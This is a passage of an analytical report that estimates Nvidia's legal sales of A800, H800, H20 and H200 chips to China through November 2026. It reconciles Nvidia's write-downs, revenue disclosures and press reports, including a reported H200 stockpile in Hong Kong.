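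Beijing had intervened before. Liu reported in *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns* that the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend Nvidia purchases weeks after President Trump agreed to let the company resume sales. In September 2025, Reuters' sources said that Chinese companies still wanted reassurance that Nvidia was processing their H20 orders, but those orders led to almost no sales. An analyst who discounts Chinese orders only for American bans will miss the risk that Beijing stops the purchases.

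News coverage can turn a request for chips into a purchase as the story is repeated. Nikkei's sources said that three companies had *asked for* about a million H20s and received fewer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* said they had "reportedly accumulated around 1 million". Nvidia's revenue for the quarter is consistent with sales of only about 400,000 H20s across all customers.

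A company's own disclosure is better evidence of a commitment than a reported order. Kwon reports that Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, announced on 13 October 2026 that it would buy 20,000 RTX Pro 5500s. But Tansun also warned in the announcement that shortages and foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery.

### Ordering ahead of a ban

Chinese companies have rushed to buy when they expected new restrictions. Fear of a ban on the A800 contributed to the 2023 orders, and KrASIA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for an H20 ban in 2024. Liu writes in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia* that ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025 and hoarded them in case Washington cut off the supply.

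Sales in the April 2025 quarter are a poor guide to normal demand because customers were buying some H20s early. Multiplying that quarter's 404,000 H20s by four gives 1.6 million a year, but customers would probably have bought fewer later in the year even without a ban.

Omdia's figures suggest the rush was unusual. Alibaba ranked below ByteDance and Tencent in 2024, so the three companies together bought at most about 690,000 Hoppers that year. Their request for a million H20s within a few months was at least 45% larger. KrASIA describes the million as roughly a full year's supply, which would be right only if the companies' needs were growing quickly or Omdia's figures were too low.

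Shortages can inflate orders further, because a customer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs. This may explain part of the six million RTX Pro 5500s. There are also signs of real demand. Chinese companies mostly avoided the similarly powerful RTX Pro 6000D in 2025 because they thought it was too expensive for its performance, but its price in China has since doubled, according to Kwon.

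### Chips delivered outside China

A Chinese company may order chips for delivery outside China. Alibaba runs data centres in 13 countries besides China, and ByteDance has them in Southeast Asia and Europe. KrASIA also reports that Chinese companies were looking for ways to buy Nvidia chips abroad through subsidiaries, affiliates and partners such as telecom operators. An analyst therefore needs to know where the chips will go before counting an order as a sale to China.

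The chip model is often the best clue to whether a reported order belongs in the China count. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, described a plan to provide ByteDance with about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Nvidia could not legally export those chips to China. ByteDance was not Nvidia's direct customer, because a Southeast Asian cloud company, Aolani, was buying the equipment from a server maker, Aivres. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip, which is clearly a price for complete systems.

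An H20 order is more likely to be for use in China than an A800 or H800 order, because a company building a data centre elsewhere could usually buy a stronger chip than the H20. The A800 and H800 were nearly as good as the chips on sale abroad, and Epoch AI says it isn't clear whether Nvidia sold them only in China.

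## What the April 2025 write-down says about unsold H20 chips

When the licence requirement stopped H20 exports on 9 April 2025, Nvidia had a large stock of the chips and had ordered parts for more. It announced several dollar figures for the effect, the best known being a $4.5 billion write-down. The write-down measures what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend, so dividing it by the price of an H20 does not give the number of unsold chips. The other figures measure what customers would have paid.

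### The figures Nvidia announced

| Figure | Amount | Valued at | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge expected in mid-April 2025 | Up to $5.5 billion | Cost | H20 stock, purchase commitments and related reserves |
| Charge booked | $4.5 billion | Cost | The same, after Nvidia reused some materials |
| H20 sales | $4.6 billion | Selling price | 27 January to 9 April 2025 |
| Sales Nvidia could not ship | $2.5 billion | Selling price | The rest of the quarter, to 27 April |
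| Forecast loss of H20 sales | About $8.0 billion | Selling price | The quarter to 27 July 2025 |

Nvidia first warned of charges of "up to approximately" $5.5 billion. Headlines such as Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* omitted the "up to". On 28 May 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported a final charge of $4.538 billion and forecast the $8.0 billion loss for the following quarter. The charge was smaller than expected because Nvidia could reuse certain materials, which it didn't identify.

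The $5.3 billion in Nvidia's full quarterly report (NVIDIA, 2025) is the total the company set aside that quarter for excess stock and purchase commitments across all its products, including the $4.5 billion for the H20. This total is only coincidentally close to the original $5.5 billion warning.

The $8.0 billion is also easy to confuse with the $4.0 billion fall in H20 sales that Nvidia gave in its next quarterly report. The $4.0 billion is the drop from $4.6 billion to the $650 million Nvidia sold outside China. The $8.0 billion is relative to what Nvidia would have expected to sell without the new rule.

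Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the first 72 days of the quarter, or about $64 million a day. It was unable to ship another $2.5 billion in the remaining 19 days, or about $132 million a day. Nvidia was therefore planning to deliver H20s at about twice the earlier pace when the government stopped it, which helps explain why it had so many on hand.

### Why the charge can't be divided by the selling price

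A company records unsold stock at what it paid to make or buy it. If it no longer expects to recover that cost, it lowers the recorded value to what it thinks it can still get and books the difference as a charge. If a chip cost $3,000 to make and would have sold for $11,400, writing it off completely adds $3,000 to the charge, which excludes the $8,400 of lost profit.

Dividing the H20 charge by a selling price of $11,400 gives about 398,000 chips. For finished chips, this count is far too low, because each chip costs Nvidia much less than it sells for. The result is close to the 404,000 H20s Nvidia sold in the quarter only because the charge and the sales revenue were similar amounts.

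But the charge also includes money for chips that Nvidia had not finished or even started. NVIDIA's quarterly report divides it as follows:

- **$1.9 billion** for H20 stock that Nvidia already held
- **$2.6 billion** for H20 purchase commitments to suppliers

Nvidia lets its contract manufacturers buy components in advance, and it can cancel or reschedule only some of those orders. Lead times have exceeded 12 months, so by April 2025 Nvidia had committed to buying parts for H20s that customers would have received much later. These parts could have been anything from a memory chip to a nearly complete processor, so the $2.6 billion of commitments can't be converted into a number of H20s.

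Even the $1.9 billion may not all be for finished chips. Nvidia's inventory includes raw materials, partly built products and finished goods, and the company didn't say how much of the H20 charge applied to each.

Well over half of the $4.5 billion charge was for purchases that Nvidia had only promised to make, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Crushes Earnings On Huge Data Center And Gaming Demand* attributed the whole amount to chips that Nvidia had produced and couldn't sell.

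### Converting the lost sales into chips

The missed sales are easier to convert, because Nvidia measured them in revenue. Dividing by the selling price gives:

| Lost H20 revenue | Chips at $10,000 | Chips at $11,400 | Chips at $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion not shipped by 27 April 2025 | 250,000 | 219,000 | 208,000 |
| $8.0 billion forecast loss for the next quarter | 800,000 | 702,000 | 667,000 |
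| Both together | 1,050,000 | 921,000 | 875,000 |

Adding the two amounts is the more natural reading, but it isn't certain to be right. Without the rule, Nvidia would have shipped the $2.5 billion in April, so its $8.0 billion forecast of what it would otherwise have sold from May to July should exclude those orders. Sales would then have risen from $7.1 billion in the April quarter to $8.0 billion in the next, which is believable. But Nvidia may have included the delayed April orders in its forecast, in which case the total was about 700,000 chips.

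The forecast also suggests that the $16 billion of H20 orders reported in early 2025 was the price of chips rather than complete servers. The $4.6 billion that Nvidia sold, the $2.5 billion it couldn't ship and the $8.0 billion it expected to lose add up to $15.1 billion, close to the reported orders. If the $16 billion had been for servers, Nvidia would have had almost no orders left to lose after April, unless customers had placed billions of dollars of new ones.

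Huang gave a larger estimate of forgone sales, $15 billion, in a podcast interview. The Standard's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*, a Reuters story from July 2025, repeated it without giving the period it covers. At $11,400 each, that would be 1.3 million chips. The estimate presumably includes the sales already in the table and some from later months, so adding it to the table would count sales twice.

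None of these conversions gives the number of chips in Nvidia's warehouses, because Nvidia can lose the sale of a chip it hasn't built yet.

### The stock reported in July 2025

The Standard's article has the only direct estimate of the stock. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in inventory in July 2025. That was a large stock for a chip that sold roughly a million units in all of 2024.

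The 219,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't ship in April would have been about a third of this stock. The forecast loss of 702,000 chips is at the top of the reported range, so Nvidia could have met most of the next quarter's expected demand from chips it already had. If the two losses did not overlap, it would have needed another 220,000 to 320,000 chips, which it could have built from the parts it had on order.

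Kress's August 2025 forecast of $2 billion to $5 billion in H20 sales is consistent with a large stock. She told analysts that Nvidia had the supply ready, according to the transcript published by VectorShift. At $11,400 each, her range is 175,000 to 439,000 chips. She was estimating what licences and customer interest might allow, so the upper figure doesn't mean that the stock had shrunk.

Reuters' sources also said that Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC, which manufactures its chips, in addition to its existing stock. Huang had said that restarting the supply chain would take nine months, so most of the new chips would not have been ready before the spring of 2026. Adding them to the inventory would give a total of up to a million H20s, when Nvidia had at most 700,000.

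### What an H20 cost to make

Combining the reported stock with the charge gives an upper limit on what Nvidia spent per chip:

| Amount divided | If Nvidia had 600,000 chips | If Nvidia had 700,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Whole charge, $4.54 billion | $7,560 | $6,480 |
| Stock on hand only, $1.9 billion | $3,170 | $2,710 |

The first row gives an upper limit of about $7,600 on the average cost of an H20, or two thirds of its selling price. It is an upper limit because it assigns the whole charge to the chips in stock, although some of the charge was for parts that Nvidia had not yet received. The limit holds only if the press report was right about the stock and Nvidia wrote off the full cost of those chips. Using the superseded $5.5 billion figure would raise the limit to about $9,200. Reuters' July story mentioned only that older figure, two months after Nvidia had booked the smaller charge.

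The second row is probably closer to the true cost, but it may be too low. Suppliers could have delivered more H20s between April and July under the $2.6 billion of commitments. The July stock would then include chips not counted in the $1.9 billion.

Nvidia's sale of H20s outside China provides a separate way to estimate the cost. In the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and released $180 million of the reserve it had created by writing down its stock. When a company sells something that it has already written off, it has no remaining cost to set against the sale, so it reverses the earlier charge. If Nvidia had written these chips off completely, the $180 million is what they originally cost:

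- $180 million ÷ $650 million ≈ 28% of the selling price
- 28% of $11,400 ≈ $3,160 per chip
- $1.9 billion ÷ $3,160 ≈ 600,000 chips

This estimate matches the lower end of the stock that Reuters' sources described, although it comes from Nvidia's accounts and an assumed price. It would be about 690,000 chips at $10,000 each, or 570,000 at $12,000. The cost share is plausible for Nvidia. In the April 2025 quarter, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 71.3% without the H20 charge, so production costs averaged about 29% of revenue across all products.

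The match is encouraging, but it depends on a sale whose terms Nvidia didn't disclose. If the customer paid a quarter less than Chinese buyers had, the same calculation gives a cost of about $2,400 per chip and a stock of 800,000 chips. If Nvidia had only partly written down the chips, or had never written down some of those it sold, each chip would have cost more than $3,160 and $1.9 billion would cover fewer of them.

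A third estimate divides the charge by the number of undelivered chips. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress tied the whole charge to orders that Nvidia had received before 9 April. Nvidia never delivered about a million of the H20s in the reported $16 billion of orders, so the charge comes to about $4,500 per undelivered chip. This estimate is rougher because it relies on a press report and leaves out the materials Nvidia reused, which may have been worth up to about $1 billion.

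A cost of $3,000 to $4,500 per chip fits most of this evidence. At $4,500, the $1.9 billion would cover only about 420,000 finished chips, and Nvidia would have received or completed the rest of the July stock after the end of April.

### The H20s sold outside China

The sale outside China was a surprise, because Kress had told analysts on a call in May that the H20 "does not have a market outside of China". On the same call, Huang described the stock as inventory "that cannot be sold or repurposed". Within two months, Nvidia had sold some of it. The charge reflected Nvidia's expectations at the time, and Nvidia could still sell the chips if a buyer appeared.

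At $11,400 each, $650 million in sales is about 57,000 chips. Nvidia had few other buyers, so it may have sold them for less. At $8,000 each, the total would be about 81,000.

Nvidia described the customer as "unrestricted" but didn't name it. The April rule required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, so the customer was presumably not an overseas subsidiary of ByteDance or another Chinese company. It could still have rented the chips to Chinese users, but this count excludes rented chips.

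The sale brought in $650 million in revenue and reduced Nvidia's costs by $180 million. *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell* (Paoli, 2025) wrongly described the $180 million as a benefit to Nvidia's "topline", meaning its revenue. Dividing $180 million by $11,400 per chip would give only 16,000 chips, less than a third of the likely number.

### What happened to the rest

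Nvidia probably recovered little of the $4.5 billion charge in the following months. Across all its products, it released $1.5 billion of such reserves in fiscal 2026, according to its annual report. Of that, $436 million came in the April 2025 quarter, leaving about $1.1 billion for the other three. Even if all of that $1.1 billion had been for the H20, Nvidia would have recovered only about a quarter of the charge by 25 January 2026. The true share was probably much smaller, because Nvidia also makes routine releases for other products. In the July quarter, the H20 sale accounted for $180 million of the $501 million total.

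Nvidia seems to have paid for many of the parts it no longer needed. Its liability for excess purchase commitments, which again covers all products, fell from $4.3 billion in April to $3.2 billion in July. Nvidia added $137 million of new charges in between, so about $1.3 billion must have come off the liability. Apart from the H20 sale, Nvidia released only $321 million of reserves that quarter. At least $970 million of the reduction therefore came from something else, most likely payments to suppliers or deliveries of parts that Nvidia moved into its written-down stock.

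Before booking the $4.5 billion charge, Nvidia subtracted the materials that it reused. Some may have gone into other Hopper-generation chips. Nvidia's H100 and H200 shipments rose in the July quarter, but Kress attributed this to demand and didn't mention H20 parts.

If Nvidia had 600,000 finished H20s and sold 57,000 of them outside China, about 543,000 remained. The roughly $60 million of H20s that it later sold to China under licence would account for about 5,000 of those. Nvidia may have stored the rest, taken them apart or scrapped them. It had already written the chips off, so scrapping them would not have produced another large charge and could have left no obvious sign in the accounts.

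### Keeping unsold chips out of the China count

The H20s that Nvidia wrote down are not part of China's stock. Nvidia made them for Chinese customers who had ordered them, but never delivered them. Counting them in China's stock is the most common mistake with the write-down. Adding 650,000 of them to Epoch AI's corrected total of 1.44 million H20s would give 2.09 million, an overstatement of 45%.

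An analyst can also make this mistake without using the write-down. Some estimates of chip supply start from the number of silicon wafers processed or the amount of memory delivered, and these count chips when they are made. An H20 count based on production would include the unsold stock, so an analyst would have to subtract 600,000 or more chips before comparing it with sales to China.

A count based on revenue doesn't need a deduction for the written-down chips, because the $4.6 billion of sales in the April 2025 quarter includes only H20s that Nvidia had sold. In a production count, the chips behind the $2.5 billion of missed sales don't need a separate deduction, because any that Nvidia had finished were already in its stock.

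The write-down covers only what Nvidia owned or had agreed to buy. H20s that server makers had bought but not yet passed on by 9 April count as Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia's accounts don't show how many of them reached China.

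## Licensed H20 and H200 sales after July 2025

From July 2025 the US government let Nvidia sell some of its restricted chips to China again under licence, first the H20 and later the H200. News outlets reported billions of dollars in expected H20 sales and orders for more than two million H200s. Nvidia has recognised at most $3.4 billion in revenue from licensed sales of the two chips, equivalent to about 5,000 H20s and 90,000 to 120,000 H200s.

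The H200 estimate conflicts with Reuters' report that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Nvidia has reported selling only about a fifth of that number to China.

### About 5,000 more H20s

In July 2025, three months after stopping H20 exports, the US government assured Nvidia that it would grant licences to resume them. It granted the first ones in August, for certain H20 products and customers, and officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue in return. Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter.

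Nvidia sold about $50 million of chips under the licences. VectorShift, summarising Nvidia's earnings call, attributes the shortfall in orders to geopolitical problems and growing competition within China. Beijing began discouraging purchases around the time the US licences allowed them.

Licensed H20 sales still totaled only about $60 million by February 2026, according to NVIDIA's annual report. At $11,400 per chip, that is about 5,300 H20s.

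The 15% payment makes little difference to the chip count. If Nvidia had subtracted the payment before reporting the $60 million, customers would have paid about $71 million, enough for 6,200 chips. If Nvidia had instead raised its price to cover the payment, the same revenue would represent 4,500 chips.

### From the H200's approval to the first sales

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The new rule capped exports of a chip at half the volume shipped for use in the United States, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) by IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP estimated that this could allow exports of between 787,000 and one million H200s.

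Applicants also had to certify that the exports would not delay American customers' orders or take manufacturing capacity away from them. The government could therefore approve far fewer chips than the cap allowed.

The first licence came in February and covered "small amounts" of H200s for specific customers. At that point, NVIDIA had earned nothing from the programme and didn't know whether China would let any of the chips in. According to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, by May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

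| Date | Event | H200s added to the count |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump announces the approval | None |
| January 2026 | New licensing rule | None |
| February 2026 | First licence | None |
| By May 2026 | Ten Chinese buyers approved | None |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | First shipments, under $890 million | At most 33,000 |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion of sales | About 89,000 |
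| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia announces that it has stopped shipping | Few or none since October |

In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress told analysts that H200s for customers based in China made up less than 1% of the July quarter's $89 billion in data centre revenue. At an assumed price of $27,000 per chip, this gives an upper limit of about 33,000 chips, though the true number may be much lower. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, said in mid-July that deliveries had begun but were very limited.

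Nvidia had chips to sell. IFP cites reports that the company had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and had made another 250,000 by early March 2026. Nvidia then paused production while it waited for Beijing's decision, and later in March Jensen Huang said it would resume. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January. At $27,000 each, those orders would be worth more than $54 billion, over twice what customers headquartered in China spent on all Nvidia products in fiscal 2025.

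Beijing held back most of these purchases. Chinese officials told companies in July that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models, according to a report in The Information relayed by AsiaOne. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, similarly thinks Beijing wants to build up demand for its own chip industry, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

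TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the American licence also required each chip to be inspected in the United States before Nvidia could ship it to the customer. An analyst who estimates American chip supply from imports could count these H200s as part of that supply, even though they soon left for China.

### The halt in November 2026

Kress, who had just become interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. According to AsiaOne's report on the call, she didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

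She also gave the $2.4 billion sales figure on that call. Bloomberg's account, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), takes the number from the same call, so it isn't independent confirmation. Nvidia included the figure in the written financial commentary it published with its results, according to Prokerala's *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures* (2026).

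The October quarter ended 23 days before the announcement. If Nvidia had kept selling at the same average pace, it would have sold another $600 million of H200s, or about 22,000 chips, in those 23 days. It probably didn't, because the outlook Kress gave on 17 November covers the whole quarter from 26 October and includes no licensed Hopper sales. That outlook should have included any such sales Nvidia had already made.

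The US government also published new export rules that week. The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), announced them on 15 November as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip restrictions by using data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two main changes for chip sellers:

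- A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for certain users headquartered in the United States.

None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists withdraws the H200 licences. The rules took effect on 19 November, after Nvidia had stopped shipping, so they didn't reduce any of the sales counted here. They could have influenced Nvidia's decision to stop, but Kress didn't mention them as a reason. The rules will mainly affect rented chips and shipments through other countries, which this count excludes.

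### The H200's price and the 25% tariff

The best available price estimate is $27,000 per chip, which IFP says was reportedly offered to Chinese buyers. Online prices in America were higher, at roughly $30,000 to $34,000, but large American customers often negotiate discounts and may have paid less than $27,000. Nvidia's totals for Hopper sales outside China imply a similar average of $25,000 per chip.

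Street prices are too high to use for estimating how many chips Nvidia sold. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. At 6.67 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by Caixin's conversion of the $2.4 billion, 6 million yuan is about $900,000. Subtracting $75,000 for the rest of the server leaves about $103,000 per chip. Dividing Nvidia's October revenue by that price would give only 23,000 H200s, about a quarter of the likely number.

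The tariff is a bigger problem for the count because nobody has published who pays it. The 25% applies when the chips enter the United States for inspection. There are three possibilities:

| Who pays the tariff | Nvidia's revenue per chip | July quarter, at most | October quarter | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays it separately, and $27,000 is the buyer's full cost | $21,600 | 41,000 | 111,000 | 152,000 |
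| Nvidia pays it out of the $27,000 | $27,000 | 33,000 | 89,000 | 122,000 |
| Nvidia adds it to the buyer's bill | $33,750 | 26,000 | 71,000 | 97,000 |

A buyer could also pay the tariff on top of the $27,000 without the money passing through Nvidia. Nvidia's revenue would still be $27,000 per chip, so the middle row would apply too.

A remark by Kress suggests that Nvidia bears at least part of the cost of the tariff. She told analysts in August that Hopper shipments were "dilutive to corporate gross margins", meaning Nvidia kept a smaller share of the revenue from them than its overall 75%. Without the tariff, the margin on an H200 sold for $27,000 would fall below 75% only if the chip cost Nvidia more than $6,750.

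The H200 probably cost less than that to make. The H20 seems to have cost between $3,000 and $4,500, and the H200 has 47% more memory. Even if the entire cost rose in proportion to memory, an H200 would cost no more than about $6,600. A tariff on the full selling price would add $6,750 and cut the margin to between 51% and 59%, well below Nvidia's average.

The middle row of the table fits Kress's remark best, and $27,000 is a reasonable selling price to use, though this is not proof. Kress also told analysts that memory prices had risen sharply in 2026, so newly made H200s may have cost more than this calculation allows. Nvidia could also have been selling complete servers, which contain parts from other companies and usually earn a lower margin.

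### What the $2.4 billion covers

Nvidia described the October sales as licensed Hopper data centre products, a broader category than single H200 chips. If it sold all of them in complete eight-chip servers, each chip would account for about $36,400 of revenue, and the total would be 66,000 chips instead of 89,000.

The H20 is also a Hopper chip, and Nvidia had licences to sell it. If a tenth of the revenue came from H20s at $11,400 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 H200s and 21,000 H20s. That would raise the number of chips to 101,000 but lower their combined computing power. Chinese customers had bought hardly any H20s in the months after the 2025 licences, so a large rise in H20 sales seems unlikely.

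Nvidia's own H200 figures are a much more reliable guide to H200 sales than the change in China revenue. China revenue rose by $3.3 billion from the April 2026 quarter to the July quarter. Treating the whole increase as H200 sales would give 123,000 chips for the July quarter alone, almost four times the maximum consistent with Nvidia's statement. At least $2.4 billion of the increase came from other products. This amount is unrelated to the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in the following quarter.

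The $2.4 billion was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the October quarter. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) had reported the first shipments in August. The rest of its headline, "but expects no data-centre revenue from them", described Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter, not the chips it had already shipped.

### The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong

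600,000 H200s at $27,000 each would be worth $16.2 billion. That is almost five times the maximum Nvidia could have earned from licensed H200s in the two quarters combined.

The other number in Reuters' report fits Nvidia's accounts well. One source said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. "Several" could mean anywhere from three companies to all ten approved buyers, for a total of 30,000 to 100,000 chips. At the reported price, Nvidia sold between 89,000 and 122,000, which is enough to supply these companies and perhaps leave tens of thousands of chips with server makers or in Hong Kong warehouses, but not nearly enough to leave 600,000.

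The chips could still have belonged to Nvidia. If the contracts left Nvidia in control of the chips until China admitted them, Nvidia would have counted them as inventory and not yet recorded revenue from them. It would have recorded any advance payments from customers as a liability.

Nvidia had enough H200s for this. It reportedly had 950,000 in stock or newly made, which leaves 828,000 after subtracting 122,000 sales, even without any production after March. The $32 billion of inventory that Nvidia reported for July could have included 600,000 H200s, which would have cost $2.6 billion to $4.0 billion to make at $4,400 to $6,600 each. Kress attributed the growth in inventory to the launch of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, and didn't break the total down by chip.

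Hong Kong would have been a strange place to store them, though. Morrison Foerster notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia would have needed licences for all 600,000 chips before sending them there. Each chip would also have gone through the American inspection. The tariff alone, at 25% of the selling price, would have been about $4 billion, paid before Nvidia knew whether Beijing would let the chips in. Keeping them in Taiwan would have been cheaper and made it easier to sell them to other buyers.

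Nvidia's results also showed no sign of a write-down. Gross margin for the October quarter was 74.8%, above the company's forecast of 74%, and writing off even $2.6 billion of H200s would have lowered the margin by about 2.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence that Nvidia didn't own the chips, because the H200, unlike the H20, has buyers outside China. Nvidia might not have needed to write off its stock when sales to China stopped.

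### Intermediaries and other routes

Server makers or distributors might have bought the chips and stored them in Hong Kong, in which case Nvidia would already have recognised the revenue. But $16.2 billion would be about 8% of Nvidia's data centre revenue for the July and October quarters combined, and Nvidia reported that licensed sales to China were less than 1% in the July quarter and 2.2% in the October quarter.

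Nvidia's classification of the buyers could account for the difference, but the quantity would still be hard to explain. Its statement for the July quarter covered "customers based in China", which might leave out H200s that a Taiwanese server maker bought for a Chinese company. However, IFP cites data showing that Nvidia sold only 150,000 H100s and H200s outside China in the second half of 2025. Intermediaries would have needed to buy four times that number for Hong Kong alone, most likely within a few months of 2026. It is more plausible that intermediaries own a small part of the stock and that Nvidia's revenue already includes it.

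Three of Reuters' sources said small quantities of H200s had also reached mainland China unofficially, through intermediaries and indirect routes. They didn't give a number, but "small quantities" suggests far fewer than 600,000. Smugglers would also have little reason to keep chips in a warehouse until Beijing approved them, especially when mainland buyers were paying about four times Nvidia's price. If some of the chips came this way, they would not count as legal sales by Nvidia.

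### A possible error in the report

The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters doesn't explain how they arrived at it. They may have been describing chips that Nvidia had set aside for Chinese customers, only some of which had reached Hong Kong. When Reuters covered the halt twelve days later, it repeated the figure alongside the $2.4 billion of sales without mentioning that the two are hard to reconcile.

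A misplaced zero in the stockpile figure would also explain the discrepancy. If Hong Kong held 60,000 chips and six companies had each imported 10,000, the total would be 120,000, almost exactly the number that Nvidia's revenue allows. Nobody has reported 60,000 chips there, so this calculation shows only what size of stockpile would match the revenue.

The most likely explanations are that the report overstated the stock or that Nvidia still owned most of it. In either case, the chips missing from Nvidia's revenue don't belong in a count of its sales. Adding 600,000 to the 122,000 would also count some chips twice if customers had already bought part of the Hong Kong stock.

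### What Nvidia's quarterly report could settle

Nvidia's full report for the October quarter should help, because these reports give China revenue, payments received in advance and the value of finished goods in inventory. Nvidia didn't file it by the 4 December deadline. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, links the delay to weaknesses Nvidia found in its financial controls. The latest available figure for China revenue is therefore $7.88 billion, for the quarter to July.

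The missing China figure would provide a direct test. Even if H200s contributed as much as they could have, Chinese customers spent at least $7.0 billion on other products in the July quarter. If they spent about the same in the October quarter, China revenue should be around $9.4 billion. If companies headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong had bought the 600,000 chips in that quarter, it would be about $23 billion.

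The $2.4 billion could still change. *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Nvidia is re-examining whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, and how it accounted for them. The newsletter doesn't connect those shipments with the H200s in Hong Kong. It also reports that Nvidia withdrew its earlier conclusions about its financial controls for fiscal 2026 and the two quarters that followed. The withdrawal doesn't by itself mean that the revenue figures were wrong.

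### Ordered, approved, sold or imported

The number of H200s depends far more on which stage an analyst counts than on the price. The last column compares each figure with the roughly 1.7 million A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold to China before the April 2025 licence requirement.

| What the analyst counts | H200s | Increase over earlier sales |
|---|---|---|
| Orders by January 2026 | More than 2 million | More than 118% |
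| The most the US volume cap would allow, as estimated by IFP | 787,000 to 1 million | 46% to 59% |
| Reported Hong Kong stock plus mainland imports | 630,000 to 700,000 | 37% to 41% |
| Purchases Beijing might approve | Fewer than 200,000 | Less than 12% |
| Sales in Nvidia's revenue, at $27,000 each | 89,000 to 122,000 | 5% to 7% |
| Reported imports by large internet companies | 30,000 to 100,000 | 2% to 6% |

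The sales row is the one that should be added to the count of earlier chips, because that count also comes from recognised revenue. The row's lower figure assumes that Nvidia sold almost no H200s in the July quarter, and the upper figure assumes that it sold as many as is consistent with its statement. The roughly 5,000 licensed H20s barely change either figure.

The imports row is the better measure of how much computing power had reached mainland China by November 2026, though it rests on one source and the word "several". The reported Hong Kong stock is relevant to how much computing power China could add quickly if Beijing changed its mind and the chips were really there.

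These differences are larger in computing power than in number of chips, because an H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H100 or H200. The 1.46 million H20s that Nvidia sold to China up to April 2025 are equivalent to about 219,000 H100s. The H200s in Nvidia's revenue add 41% to 56% of that amount, with fewer than a tenth as many chips. The reported Hong Kong stock would have 2.7 times the computing power of all those H20s.

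## Adding up the total and checking it against other counts

Nvidia legally sold about 1.8 million A800s, H800s, H20s and H200s to China up to November 2026, with a likely range of 1.4 million to 2.0 million. About four in five were H20s. The market research firm IDC has a far larger figure of about 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025 alone. The revenue method gives about 500,000 chips for that year. IDC probably includes many cheaper cards that this count leaves out.

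### Units by chip

| Chip | Low | Central | High | Known to have reached mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 93,000 | 121,000 | 158,000 | No count exists |
| H800 | 94,000 | 116,000 | 144,000 | No count exists |
| H20, to April 2025 | 1,100,000 | 1,460,000 | 1,600,000 | No count exists |
| H20, licensed later | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | No count exists |
| H200 | 71,000 | 105,000 | 152,000 | 30,000 to 100,000 |
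| Sum of the column | 1,363,000 | 1,807,000 | 2,060,000 | – |

The low, central and high columns are recognised sales. The H200 range is wide because nobody has published who pays the 25% tariff.

Nothing blocked imports of the A800, H800 and H20 while Nvidia could legally sell them, so nearly all of those chips probably reached the mainland, apart from any that Chinese companies bought for use abroad. For the H200, sales and arrivals could differ a lot. The arrivals figure comes from one source, and neither column includes the stock reported in Hong Kong.

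The central H20 figure is close to the top of its range, so it is more likely to be too high than too low. The opposite is true of the A800 and H800, but Nvidia sold six times as many H20s as A800s and H800s combined. So the true total is more likely to be below 1.8 million than above it.

### How to combine the ranges

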